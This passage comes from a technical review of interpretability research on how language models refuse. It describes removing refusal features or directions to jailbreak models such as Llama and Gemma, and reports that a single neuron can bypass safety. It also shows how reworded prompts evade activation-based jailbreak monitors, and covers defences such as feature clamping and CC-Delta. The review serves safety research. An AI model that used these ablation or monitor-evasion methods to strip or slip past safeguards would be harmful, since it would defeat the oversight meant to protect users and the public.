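$$\hat{y}(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its individual weight. Each feature also has a short vector $v_i$, and the weight for a pair of features is the dot product of their vectors. With 10,000 features, vectors of 20 entries would require only 200,000 numbers, compared with nearly 50 million for a separate weight for each pair.

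The researchers trained the factorization machine to distinguish 521 harmful prompts from 521 harmless ones, and it classified 98 per cent of the test prompts correctly. They then ranked features by how closely their vectors resembled those of the critical features, and ablated the highest-ranked ones together with the critical features that were active.

| Features ablated | Llama: prompts answered | Gemma: prompts answered |
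|---|---|---|
| All critical features from pruning | 70% | 33% |
| Only the active ones | 43% | 12% |
| Active ones plus those from the factorization machine | 57% | 31% |

The added features recovered about half of the loss in Llama and most of it in Gemma. They also enlarged the lists to 556 features in Llama and 2,702 in Gemma.

For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe, which has no pair terms, and ranked Llama's features by the size of their probe weights. Ablating the probe's top features produced a jailbreak on 101 prompts, compared with 330 for the factorization machine's features alone. The researchers conclude that refusal features interact non-linearly. However, the factorization machine's ranking started from features already known to affect refusal, while the probe's ranking did not, and this difference could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would rank the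 probe's features by their relation to the same critical features.

The factorization machine is also poorly suited to finding backups. The training data came from runs without ablation, where $b$ is always zero. Every term containing $b$ is then zero too, so the model has no information about it. Redundancy between two active features raises a different problem. If either feature is enough for refusal, the rule is

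$$y=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 0 or 1. The weight on the pair is $-1$, but two features with similar vectors have a positive dot product. Ranking by similarity therefore favours features that reinforce each other over features that can replace each other. The labels also separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the model learns to recognise harm, which is not quite the same as predicting refusal.

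Ablating the new features affected the critical features much more in Llama than in Gemma. In Llama, it silenced an average of 12 per cent of the active critical features and weakened the rest by 81 per cent. In Gemma, it silenced 3 per cent and did not weaken the others. The new features alone flipped only 8 prompts in Gemma. This suggests that many of the new features in Llama feed into the critical ones, while those in Gemma do not.

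In the other direction, ablating the critical features deactivated all of the new features in Gemma but only 10 per cent in Llama. The Gemma result is puzzling because ablating the new features as well raised the success rate from 12 to 31 per cent, although ablating inactive features should have no effect. One possible reason is that the test of feature activity ablated all the critical features, while the test of success rate ablated only the active ones.

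### One refusal direction or several

The search for critical features started from a single refusal direction, but a model may have others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a random direction until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also used a penalty to keep the removal from changing answers to harmless requests.

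They then looked for concept cones, regions in which every direction has these effects. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains all the mixtures of $N$ basis directions with weights that are not negative:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i:\ \lambda_i\ge 0\right\}\quad\text{excluding zero}$$

With two basis directions, the cone is a wedge that contains both and everything between them. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they studied, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

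The basis directions are at right angles but not necessarily independent. Removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but a later layer may use the first to compute the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer.

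The researchers found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together produced more jailbreaks, and ablating four produced more than ablating the usual refusal direction. Because they trained every direction towards the same target answers, they may have missed other refusal mechanisms.

A model can have several independent refusal directions without having backups. Removing just one of these directions caused some jailbreaks, which would not happen if another direction were a full backup. The directions may instead add up, with the model refusing only when their total passes a threshold. For example, suppose two directions contribute $a$ and $b$, and the model refuses when $a+b$ exceeds 1.5. If both are 1, removing either one ends the refusal. In that case, more directions would give an attacker more places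 to intervene.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for eleven kinds of refusal. The directions for hate speech and help with crime are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests are almost perpendicular, at $-0.06$. Yet steering along any of the eleven produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited safety or said that it did not understand. At the highest strengths the models refused almost everything, so only the results at lower strengths can show differences in how well the directions control refusal.

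For each of eleven kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 421 and 591 features appeared in all eleven lists. These shared features could explain why the refusal directions have similar effects, and a larger set of specialised features could explain the differences in style.

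Whether different kinds of refusal share a mechanism may depend on the layer. Khindkar and Povarova ablated separate components for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself. At an early layer, only ablating the component for questions about the model had a noticeable effect. Ablating the harm component began to have an effect in the middle of the network, and at a late layer it also affected refusals of questions about the model. This pattern would fit separate mechanisms for recognising the two kinds of request, followed by a shared one for writing the refusal.

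Whether refusal has one dimension or several also depends on the measure. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the total squared variation divided by the squared variation along the largest axis. Three equal axes give a stable rank of 3, while one dominant axis and two others with a tenth of its squared variation each give 1.2. Refusal activations had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, so a single axis can hold much of the variation even when others affect behaviour. Training on more varied refusal wording could raise the stable rank and weaken attacks that remove a refusal direction.

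Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that refusal also has several dimensions in Qwen 3, one of the newer models that reason at length before answering. Over-refusal may involve even more dimensions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80 per cent of the variation took substantially more dimensions for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

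### Redundancy across layers and components

If several layers contribute to refusal, removing any one part may have little effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this by ablating each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model separately, and the refusal rate never changed. In a 40-layer model, ablating attention in one layer at a time substantially reduced refusal only at the first layer, where it also damaged the model's output. These results show that no single attention head in the small model is indispensable for refusal, but they do not prove that the heads back each other up. The MLP layers were left intact and could carry refusal instead.

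In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each refused half of the harmful test prompts before any intervention. Removing the direction for help with crime cut the refusal rate to zero in Gemma but only to 42 per cent in Llama. The researchers suggest that Llama has redundant paths that survived the ablation. A poorly chosen direction could produce the same result. The researchers measured the direction at a fixed middle layer, whereas Prakash and colleagues compared directions from every layer and kept the most effective one.

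Redundancy also appears in the weights. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, increased refusal by zeroing rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. They selected the rows with two methods for estimating influence. The two selections shared only 3 to 6 per cent of their rows, yet zeroing either one made models refuse more harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one selection raised refusals of crime-related requests to 93 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for random rows from the same layers. Many different edits can therefore strengthen refusal, but the experiment does not show that equally many parts of the model must fail before refusal disappears.

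*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against relying on redundancy for protection. It reports that targeting one MLP neuron can bypass refusal, based on seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. One of them is Llama-3.1-8B, the model that seemed to have redundant paths. The two findings are compatible if several paths detect harm but later meet at a shared point, because redundancy before that point would not protect the point itself.

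### Accidental damage and incomplete lists

Redundancy may still make refusal harder to break by accident, since accidental damage is unlikely to hit a feature and its backups together. Ablating random active features almost never produced a jailbreak in Llama or Gemma, and the small Qwen model kept refusing after the loss of any single attention head. But an attacker with white-box access can search for a feature and its backups, or for a point shared by the different routes to refusal.

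For an auditor, redundancy means that any list of critical features is likely to be incomplete. Testing features in pairs does not solve the problem. Suppose a third feature, $c=\max(0,1-a-b)$, also contributes to refusal. Ablating $a$ and $b$ together then activates $c$, and refusal continues at full strength. Llama's 110 critical features alone form 5,995 pairs and 215,820 groups of three. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model of biological cells, where redundancy was deeper among groups of three features than among pairs.

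A more efficient search ablates the known features first, looks for others that become active or more influential, and then repeats. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this principle for attention heads. Such a search can find backups that don't show up in normal runs, but it cannot establish that none remain. Some backup routes may also pass through the reconstruction error.

The list also depends on the SAE dictionary and the setting. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features, so repeating the search with another SAE could produce a substantially different list. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weaker ablation of a refusal direction broke refusal when models were using software tools than when they were in conversation. An auditor who tested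 only conversations would have overestimated how much ablation the models' refusals could withstand.

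## What happens to these features when a jailbreak succeeds

The experiments described so far changed refusal by editing a model's activations directly. Most jailbreaks change only the prompt, which changes the features indirectly. To find which features a jailbreak affects, researchers usually compare feature activations on the jailbreak prompt with those on a plain version of the same request that the model refuses.

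### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for separate harm and refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They shortlisted the SAE features closest to the refusal direction, then used gradients to estimate which most affected the first word of the answer. They ran this search on seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that came up in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and those that came up in only some categories harm features.

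Suppressing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features, even in the category where the researchers had found them. In Llama, suppressing the harm features alone had little effect. But in each test the researchers held the other set of features at its original values, so suppressing the harm features could not affect the answers by changing the refusal features.

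In a second experiment, they suppressed the harm features and let the refusal features respond.

| Result of suppressing features | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-feature activity, harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal-feature activity, random features | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of opening with "I", harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of opening with "I", random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

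The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, yet had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the harm features help activate the refusal features. But both sets came from a shortlist near one refusal direction, so the models may have other harm features that the search missed.

### How jailbreaks change the two sets

Yeo and colleagues then used a public collection of harmful requests reworded to look harmless. About 70 per cent of these jailbreaks worked on each model. The researchers had another language model restore the plain wording, and kept only the pairs in which the target model refused the plain version. Gemma refused 38 per cent of the plain versions and Llama 42 per cent, so the results cover a minority of the jailbreaks.

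| Fall in activity from plain request to jailbreak | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

The researchers chose the refusal features for their effect on refusal, so these features would be expected to be less active when the model complies. The activity of the harm features is more informative. It hardly changed in Llama, which suggests that the successful jailbreaks mostly left the harm signal in place and weakened refusal in some other way. In Gemma, the activity of both sets of features fell sharply.

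The researchers also tested suffixes, pieces of text added after an otherwise unchanged request. The suffixes reduced refusal-feature activity by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. In one example from Gemma, a single word caused a large fall, and also suppressing the harm features made little further difference. The word and the harm features may therefore act on refusal through the same pathway.

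*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) later found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using features selected by comparing requests with and without a jailbreak. All of the top 25 features became less active under the jailbreak, and 19 of them did not activate on any jailbreak in the training sample.

A feature can become inactive because the new wording no longer activates it, or because other features inhibit it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* measured the two influences separately. It used an automated attack to reword refused requests until the model complied, then examined ten safety features in each of three chat models. Of the 30 features, 20 became less active, and inhibition from other features increased for 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, inhibition quadrupled and the feature's activity fell by 80 per cent.

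The other ten features became more active, including the feature in Gemma-3-4B whose ablation had ended the most refusals, 82.5 per cent of those tested. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusing plain requests even when a jailbreak does not suppress it.

When the researchers left the prompt unchanged and amplified the inhibiting features as strongly as they could, the safety feature's activity fell by 42 per cent on average, and the models answered 29 per cent of the requests they had previously refused. When the researchers amplified random features in the same layers instead, the models answered 5 per cent. The inhibiting features may also have affected refusal in other ways, so the fall in the safety feature's activity may not explain the whole effect.

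### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for a small set of changes that would make a model refuse one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the plain request at a chosen layer. It selects one token of the jailbreak and one SAE feature, then replaces the activation along that feature's direction with the value from the plain request:

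$$\tilde{h}_j=h_j+\left[v\cdot(h_o-h_j)\right]v$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at the jailbreak token, $h_o$ is the activation at a matching token of the plain request, and $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The rest of the activation stays the same.

LOCA chooses the token and feature by estimating how far each possible replacement would move the model's prediction of the first word towards its prediction for the plain request. It measures the gap between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when they are identical. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the edit, as in intervention attribution, but for a single prompt. LOCA makes the replacement with the most negative estimate, then recalculates the gradients because one replacement can alter the effect of the next. It repeats these steps up to 20 times.

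Kumar and Ahuja drew their test cases from 10,800 jailbreak prompts produced by 35 methods. Restoring refusal took an average of 6 to 8 replacements in Llama-3.1-8B's early layers. In suitable layers of the other models, it took about 9 in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B. Two older methods, which average their gradients over all tokens and choose every change in advance, usually failed even after 20 replacements. One of them was an adapted version of the method by Yeo and colleagues.

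These results measure refusal by the first word of the answer. When a classifier judged the full answers on 50 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA again prevented more jailbreaks than the older methods. But some jailbreak answers open with the same word as a refusal and then comply. This happened in 10 per cent of the eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, and LOCA has little to correct in these cases.

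The classifier that identified the successful jailbreaks may also have marked too many answers as harmful. For *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 40 answers that the same classifier had marked as harmful. Only 3 met a stricter standard, which required harmful content that someone could act on.

LOCA's causal check shows that the replacements are enough to restore refusal, but not that the jailbreak worked by making the opposite changes. LOCA did about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens at random, and they suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the replacements may add a general refusal signal instead of repairing what the jailbreak altered. Researchers could test this by making the same replacements in harmless prompts with similar framing and checking whether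 the model refuses them.

In one case study, a role-play jailbreak led Llama to explain how to obtain illegal firearms. Two replacements in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active after requests for computer code. This suggests the role-play made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

An early layer required five replacements, which were harder to interpret. They involved features associated with generic text, website notices and chemical companies. The last replacement strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, although one would expect weakening that feature to restore refusal.

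In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) searched for features that make answers more harmful when amplified. For each of 265 prompts from 14 categories of harm, they extracted harmful concepts from an unsafe answer, found the prompt tokens most closely related to those concepts and grouped the SAE features active on these tokens. They then amplified a group's top three features in Gemma-2-2B, one layer at a time, and a language model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5.

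Amplifying the features raised the harm score in 17.4 per cent of 10,306 trials. Amplifying the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts raised it in 6.0 per cent. Starting from the single most relevant token worked about as well as using all the related tokens. The effects were strongest in the middle and late layers.

The harmless rewrites show that the effect depends on the prompt. Showing that it also depends on the chosen features would require amplifying random features on the original prompts. The model also appears to have been the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which was not trained to refuse, so a higher harm score doesn't necessarily mean that a refusal mechanism failed. The effect was slight in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

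The feature labels are also hard to connect with the harm. For one prompt about financial crime, the three amplified features had labels about weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical symbols. These labels give little support for Das and colleagues' view that most of the features they inspected are linked to the harm category.

### Whether one explanation covers many jailbreaks

The results are consistent with different jailbreaks reaching a shared final stage of refusal by different routes. Yeo and colleagues found that their general refusal features overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the features they selected for individual jailbreaks. In Llama and Gemma-2-2B, LOCA's replacements fell mostly on the user's request in early layers. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards punctuation and the fixed chat markers that follow every request, where the model may have gathered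 information from the whole prompt.

A general explanation may therefore describe the late stage well without explaining why a particular prompt affected it. Kumar and Ahuja argue for separate explanations because different attacks may strengthen or weaken different concepts. Counting how often the same features recur in LOCA's explanations would help show how much attacks differ in the way they affect the late stage.

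*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to identify the features important to individual jailbreaks using attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence each other and the output for one prompt. Ablating the most active features did not produce the expected change in behaviour. The researchers suggest that highly active features may have little influence, that other features may have compensated, or that the graph may have misrepresented the causes.

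Two similar prompts can also lead to refusal for different reasons. Anthropic researchers had studied a disguised request for bomb-making instructions that Claude 3.5 Haiku partly complied with. The model identified the topic as bombs, but the bomb-making features became active only after it began to answer. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a similar disguise that failed. They expected the bomb-making features to explain the refusal, but found no sign of them in the attribution graph.

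Chen and Lindsey then changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb. Claude still refused and wrongly said the request was about creating explosives, although it answered the same question when it was worded plainly. Using the graph, they traced the refusal to features for harmful requests, and from there mostly to error nodes, which stand for activity that the graph's features do not capture. Claude may have learned to refuse requests disguised in that way, but they found no direct evidence for this.

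### A single decisive feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In another Anthropic study, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Steering against a single refusal feature restored it to 93 per cent.

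The harmful statement left the model's information about the correct answer mostly intact. A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93 per cent of cases. However, the model often failed to use this information.

The failure arose in attention heads that normally copy the correct option forward. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. Leaving out scaling, feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at an earlier one contribute

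$$z_i z_j\,(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$$

to the score, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights for making queries and keys. This contribution can be positive or negative. Normally, a feature for needing an answer combines with the feature for correct answers and raises the score of the right option. After a harmful statement, a refusal feature combines with features that detect harm and lowers it. This second interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

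Suppose the right option normally scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1. If the refusal feature subtracts 1.5 from the right option's score and 0.2 from the wrong one's, the scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the head favours the wrong option. Removing the refusal feature's contribution restores the original order.

One feature can be decisive partly because the task is narrow. There are only two options, so a small change in their scores can reverse the answer. Every question has the same format and probably uses many of the same attention heads. The model already represents the correct answer, so steering only has to remove the interference with it. In an open-ended answer, the model produces many words and can start refusing at any point, so other features have more chances to affect the outcome.

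The harm side of the mechanism was less simple, even in this narrow task. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but required steering more layers. The researchers suggest that harm detection is spread over more of the network than the refusal feature. They also found unexplained contributions from the error term and presented the whole study as preliminary.

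The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour emerged after the initial training. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users asked for a medical diagnosis or help with fraud, but they did not report that a single feature controlled those refusals.

### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activations

If jailbreaks leave a recognisable pattern in a model's activations, a monitor could flag them before the model answers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained simple classifiers on internal activations from eight models, and these separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well. They also used the classifiers to choose which layers to skip in a Llama model that lacked its usual safeguards. Skipping those layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting broken text as a stopped jailbreak, and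 left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected.

Three of the eight models were base models with no training to refuse, so the classifiers may be recognising the unusual style of jailbreak prompts rather than a failure to refuse. The training and test jailbreaks also came from related collections, and neither included attacks produced by automated optimisation. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the prompts are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

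Yeo and colleagues trained linear detection probes on plain requests, both harmful and harmless, then tested them on successful jailbreaks, a kind of prompt absent from training. Probes that used only the refusal features scored 85 per cent in Gemma and 66 per cent in Llama, while probes that used the full activations scored 52 and 3 per cent.

These scores are easy to misread because the researchers, who wanted the probe to follow the model's refusal signal, counted "harmless" as the right label for a successful jailbreak. Llama's full-activation probe scored low because it labelled 97 per cent of the jailbreaks harmful, which is what a safety monitor should do. But it may have labelled almost everything harmful, as a probe on random features did. The test prompts were all harmful, so they could not reveal false alarms. A monitor might do better by looking for a strong harm signal and a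 weak refusal signal, at least in models like Llama, where jailbreaks leave the harm features mostly unchanged.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random jailbreak a higher score than a random harmless prompt. The highest average AUROC was 0.962. But with thresholds meant to flag only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 per cent of jailbreaks on average.

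A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every jailbreak at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every jailbreak scores above 92 per cent of harmless prompts and below the other 8 per cent. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts is higher than every jailbreak's score, so it catches none. This nearly happened in Llama-3-8B, where one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on a family of suffix attacks but caught only 0.2 per cent of them at the same false-positive rate. A simple filter for improbable text caught all of those attacks, although it missed most jailbreaks in other families.

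The same detector's thresholds, set to flag 5 per cent of curated harmless prompts, flagged between 12 and 27 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Adding examples of the missed attack family to the detector's reference data raised detection of that family in Llama-3-8B to 100 per cent, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. In a Mistral model, the same addition lowered average detection of the other families from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent and did not improve detection of the target family.

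None of these attackers tried to evade the detectors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included adaptive attacks, which adjust a prompt to the system they target. A probe in the middle of the model blocked 89 per cent of plain harmful prompts but none of the adaptively attacked ones. A probe in an earlier layer also blocked none of the attacked ones. It was largely detecting topic, since it distinguished two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.866) better than harmful from harmless requests (AUROC 0.643). The same harmful requests scored much lower on both probes after the attack, so rewording a prompt can hide it from a monitor as well as get it past the model's refusal.

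## Strengthening refusal through features, and what it costs

A developer can try to restore the refusal that a jailbreak suppresses instead of flagging the jailbreak. They can strengthen refusal features while the model runs, or train the model to refuse even when those features are weak. Either approach can make the model refuse harmless requests or do worse on ordinary tasks.

### Clamping one refusal feature

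O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. They had the model refuse one plainly harmful request and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidate features to a high value on 250 test prompts and chose the one that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently. For comparison, they tried a written instruction telling the model to consider safety before answering.

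| Phi-3 Mini, per cent | No defence | Safety instruction | Feature clamped at 10 | Feature clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy on arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

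Clamping made the model refuse far more harmful requests, many of them written as jailbreaks. But it also made the model refuse many harmless requests and give more wrong answers on tests unrelated to safety. At the higher setting, the general knowledge score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The researchers found no refusals among the answers to these tests, so excess caution did not cause the drop in accuracy. On the general knowledge test, the steered model chose option C much more often than the others. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered the scores, sometimes by more, which suggests that this kind of clamping, rather than refusal, causes the problem.

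The loss of accuracy may come from how clamping changes the activation, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test the cause. A clamp at $c$ changes the activation by $(c-z_i)\,d_i$ at every token. On an arithmetic problem, a refusal feature is normally inactive, so $z_i=0$ and the change is the full $c\,d_i$. On a harmful request, the feature may already be partly active, so the change is smaller. A high clamp can therefore disturb harmless prompts more than harmful ones.

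Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trade-off. Clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and lowered general knowledge accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent. Arithmetic accuracy reportedly fell from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent, but the paper gives the same final figure for one of the over-refusal tests, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The safety instruction did better than either clamp against multi-turn jailbreaks and barely reduced accuracy, but it was less effective against single harmful prompts. On a separate set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it raised the refusal rate from 21.6 to 55.2 per cent, a larger increase than either clamp caused.

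### Steering only on suspicious prompts

Harmless prompts do not need steering, so O'Brien and colleagues suggested using a classifier to decide when to apply it. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *REINS*. They built a benchmark of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering framed as advice on a film's crowdfunding campaign. Their main test model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

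They first adapted the method of O'Brien and colleagues to this model. Harmful answers fell from 90.3 to 65.0 per cent, but explicit refusals also fell, from 3.7 to 2.3 per cent. Broken text rose from 0.3 to 19.0 per cent, an increase about three-quarters as large as the fall in harmful answers. Counting only harmful answers would have made the method look much better than it was.

REINS also suppresses the features that support a harmful answer. It runs the model once without steering and uses gradients to find the features that contributed most to the opening of the answer. In a second run, it sets these features to zero and adds fixed amounts to a set of refusal features over the first few tokens. Harmful answers fell to 26.3 per cent, explicit refusals rose to 63.7 per cent and broken text stayed at 2.7 per cent. Suppressing the harmful features alone made many answers harmless without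 turning them into refusals, while strengthening the refusal features alone left many answers harmful.

REINS lowered accuracy on a harder version of the general knowledge test from 50.0 to 45.4 per cent when it was applied to every prompt. The gate compares a prompt's SAE features with the pattern typical of harmful prompts, and turns on steering only if they are similar enough. With the gate, accuracy was 49.9 per cent and the rate of harmful answers was 26.7 per cent, so the gate recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy while keeping nearly all of the safety benefit.

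These results may not carry over to a deployed chat model. The main tests used base models, which have no safety training, and the researchers had revised the benchmark's prompts to work better against the same 4-billion-parameter model. An attacker who can disguise a prompt from an internal monitor might also keep the gate from turning on.

### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a defence called Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta). CC-Delta chooses features by how a jailbreak changes them, and typically steers tens to hundreds of features instead of one.

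The method starts with pairs of prompts. One is a harmful request, and the other is a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word inside a longer text, such as a role-play. Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the added text can change the activations on the request even though its wording is the same. CC-Delta encodes the request's tokens in both prompts with an SAE, averages each feature over those tokens and takes the difference. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, this is

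$$\delta_f^{(i)}=\bar z_{f,\,\mathrm{plain}}^{(i)}-\bar z_{f,\,\mathrm{jailbreak}}^{(i)}$$

A positive value means the feature was weaker in the jailbreak. Comparing only the matching tokens keeps the subject of the role-play from affecting the measurement.

CC-Delta then discards features that differ in more than 95 per cent of pairs, because such changes probably reflect the general format of the jailbreaks. For each remaining feature, it uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to go in one direction. This test ranks the non-zero differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The smallest SAE in the study has about 65,000 features. If jailbreaks had no effect on any of them, a 5 per cent threshold would still select more than 3,000 by chance, so CC-Delta corrects for the number of tests.

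It ranks the features that pass by

$$R_f=\frac{\left|\mathrm{median}_i\,\delta_f^{(i)}\right|}{\mathrm{std}_i\,\delta_f^{(i)}+\epsilon}$$

where $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one feature changes by 4, 5 and 6 in three pairs, and another changes by 0, 5 and 40. Both have a median of 5, but the standard deviations are about 0.8 and 18, so the first feature scores about 6 and the second about 0.3. The ranking favours changes that are consistent over changes that are occasionally large.

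While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts the top-ranked features, the set $S$, by their average difference over the $N$ training pairs:

$$z'_f=z_f+\alpha\Delta_f\quad\text{for } f\in S,\qquad \Delta_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_f^{(i)}$$

The developer sets the strength $\alpha$ and the number of features. If a feature averaged 5 on plain requests and 1 in jailbreaks, then $\Delta_f=4$, and setting $\alpha=1$ adds 4 to the feature at every token. The method then decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error back.

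### Why the shift is one ordinary vector

With the reconstruction error added back, an edit to SAE features changes the activation by $\sum_{f\in S}(z'_f-z_f)\,d_f$. In CC-Delta, each difference $z'_f-z_f$ is the constant $\alpha\Delta_f$, so

$$\tilde h=h+v,\qquad v=\alpha\sum_{f\in S}\Delta_f\,d_f$$

The vector $v$ does not depend on the prompt or the token, so a developer can calculate it once and add it to the residual stream without running the SAE again. Ablation and clamping require running the SAE each time, because the change they make depends on how active each feature already is.

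The researchers compared the two procedures on all four of their models. The resulting activations differed by less than one part in five million on average, which is rounding error. Running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

The SAE therefore matters only for choosing $v$. A common way to build a steering vector without an SAE is to take the average difference between two sets of full activations. Calculated on the same tokens, that average would be

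$$\sum_{\text{all } f}\Delta_f\,d_f+\left(\bar e_{\mathrm{plain}}-\bar e_{\mathrm{jailbreak}}\right)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error. CC-Delta keeps the terms for the selected features and drops all the others, along with the error. If dropping them removes changes unrelated to safety, the vector should do less damage.

Tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. Leaving out either the token matching or the statistical filter worsened the balance between safety and general performance. Leaving out both gave high safety scores but ruined the model's other abilities. When the researchers matched tokens for a vector built from full activations, the vector no longer improved safety.

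The selected features can be hard to interpret. Among the top 25 in Llama, some have labels that refer to freedom of speech, musicians or health drinks, and others have no recognisable pattern. An auditor could verify that the vector works without being able to explain what each part of it does.

### What CC-Delta gains and costs

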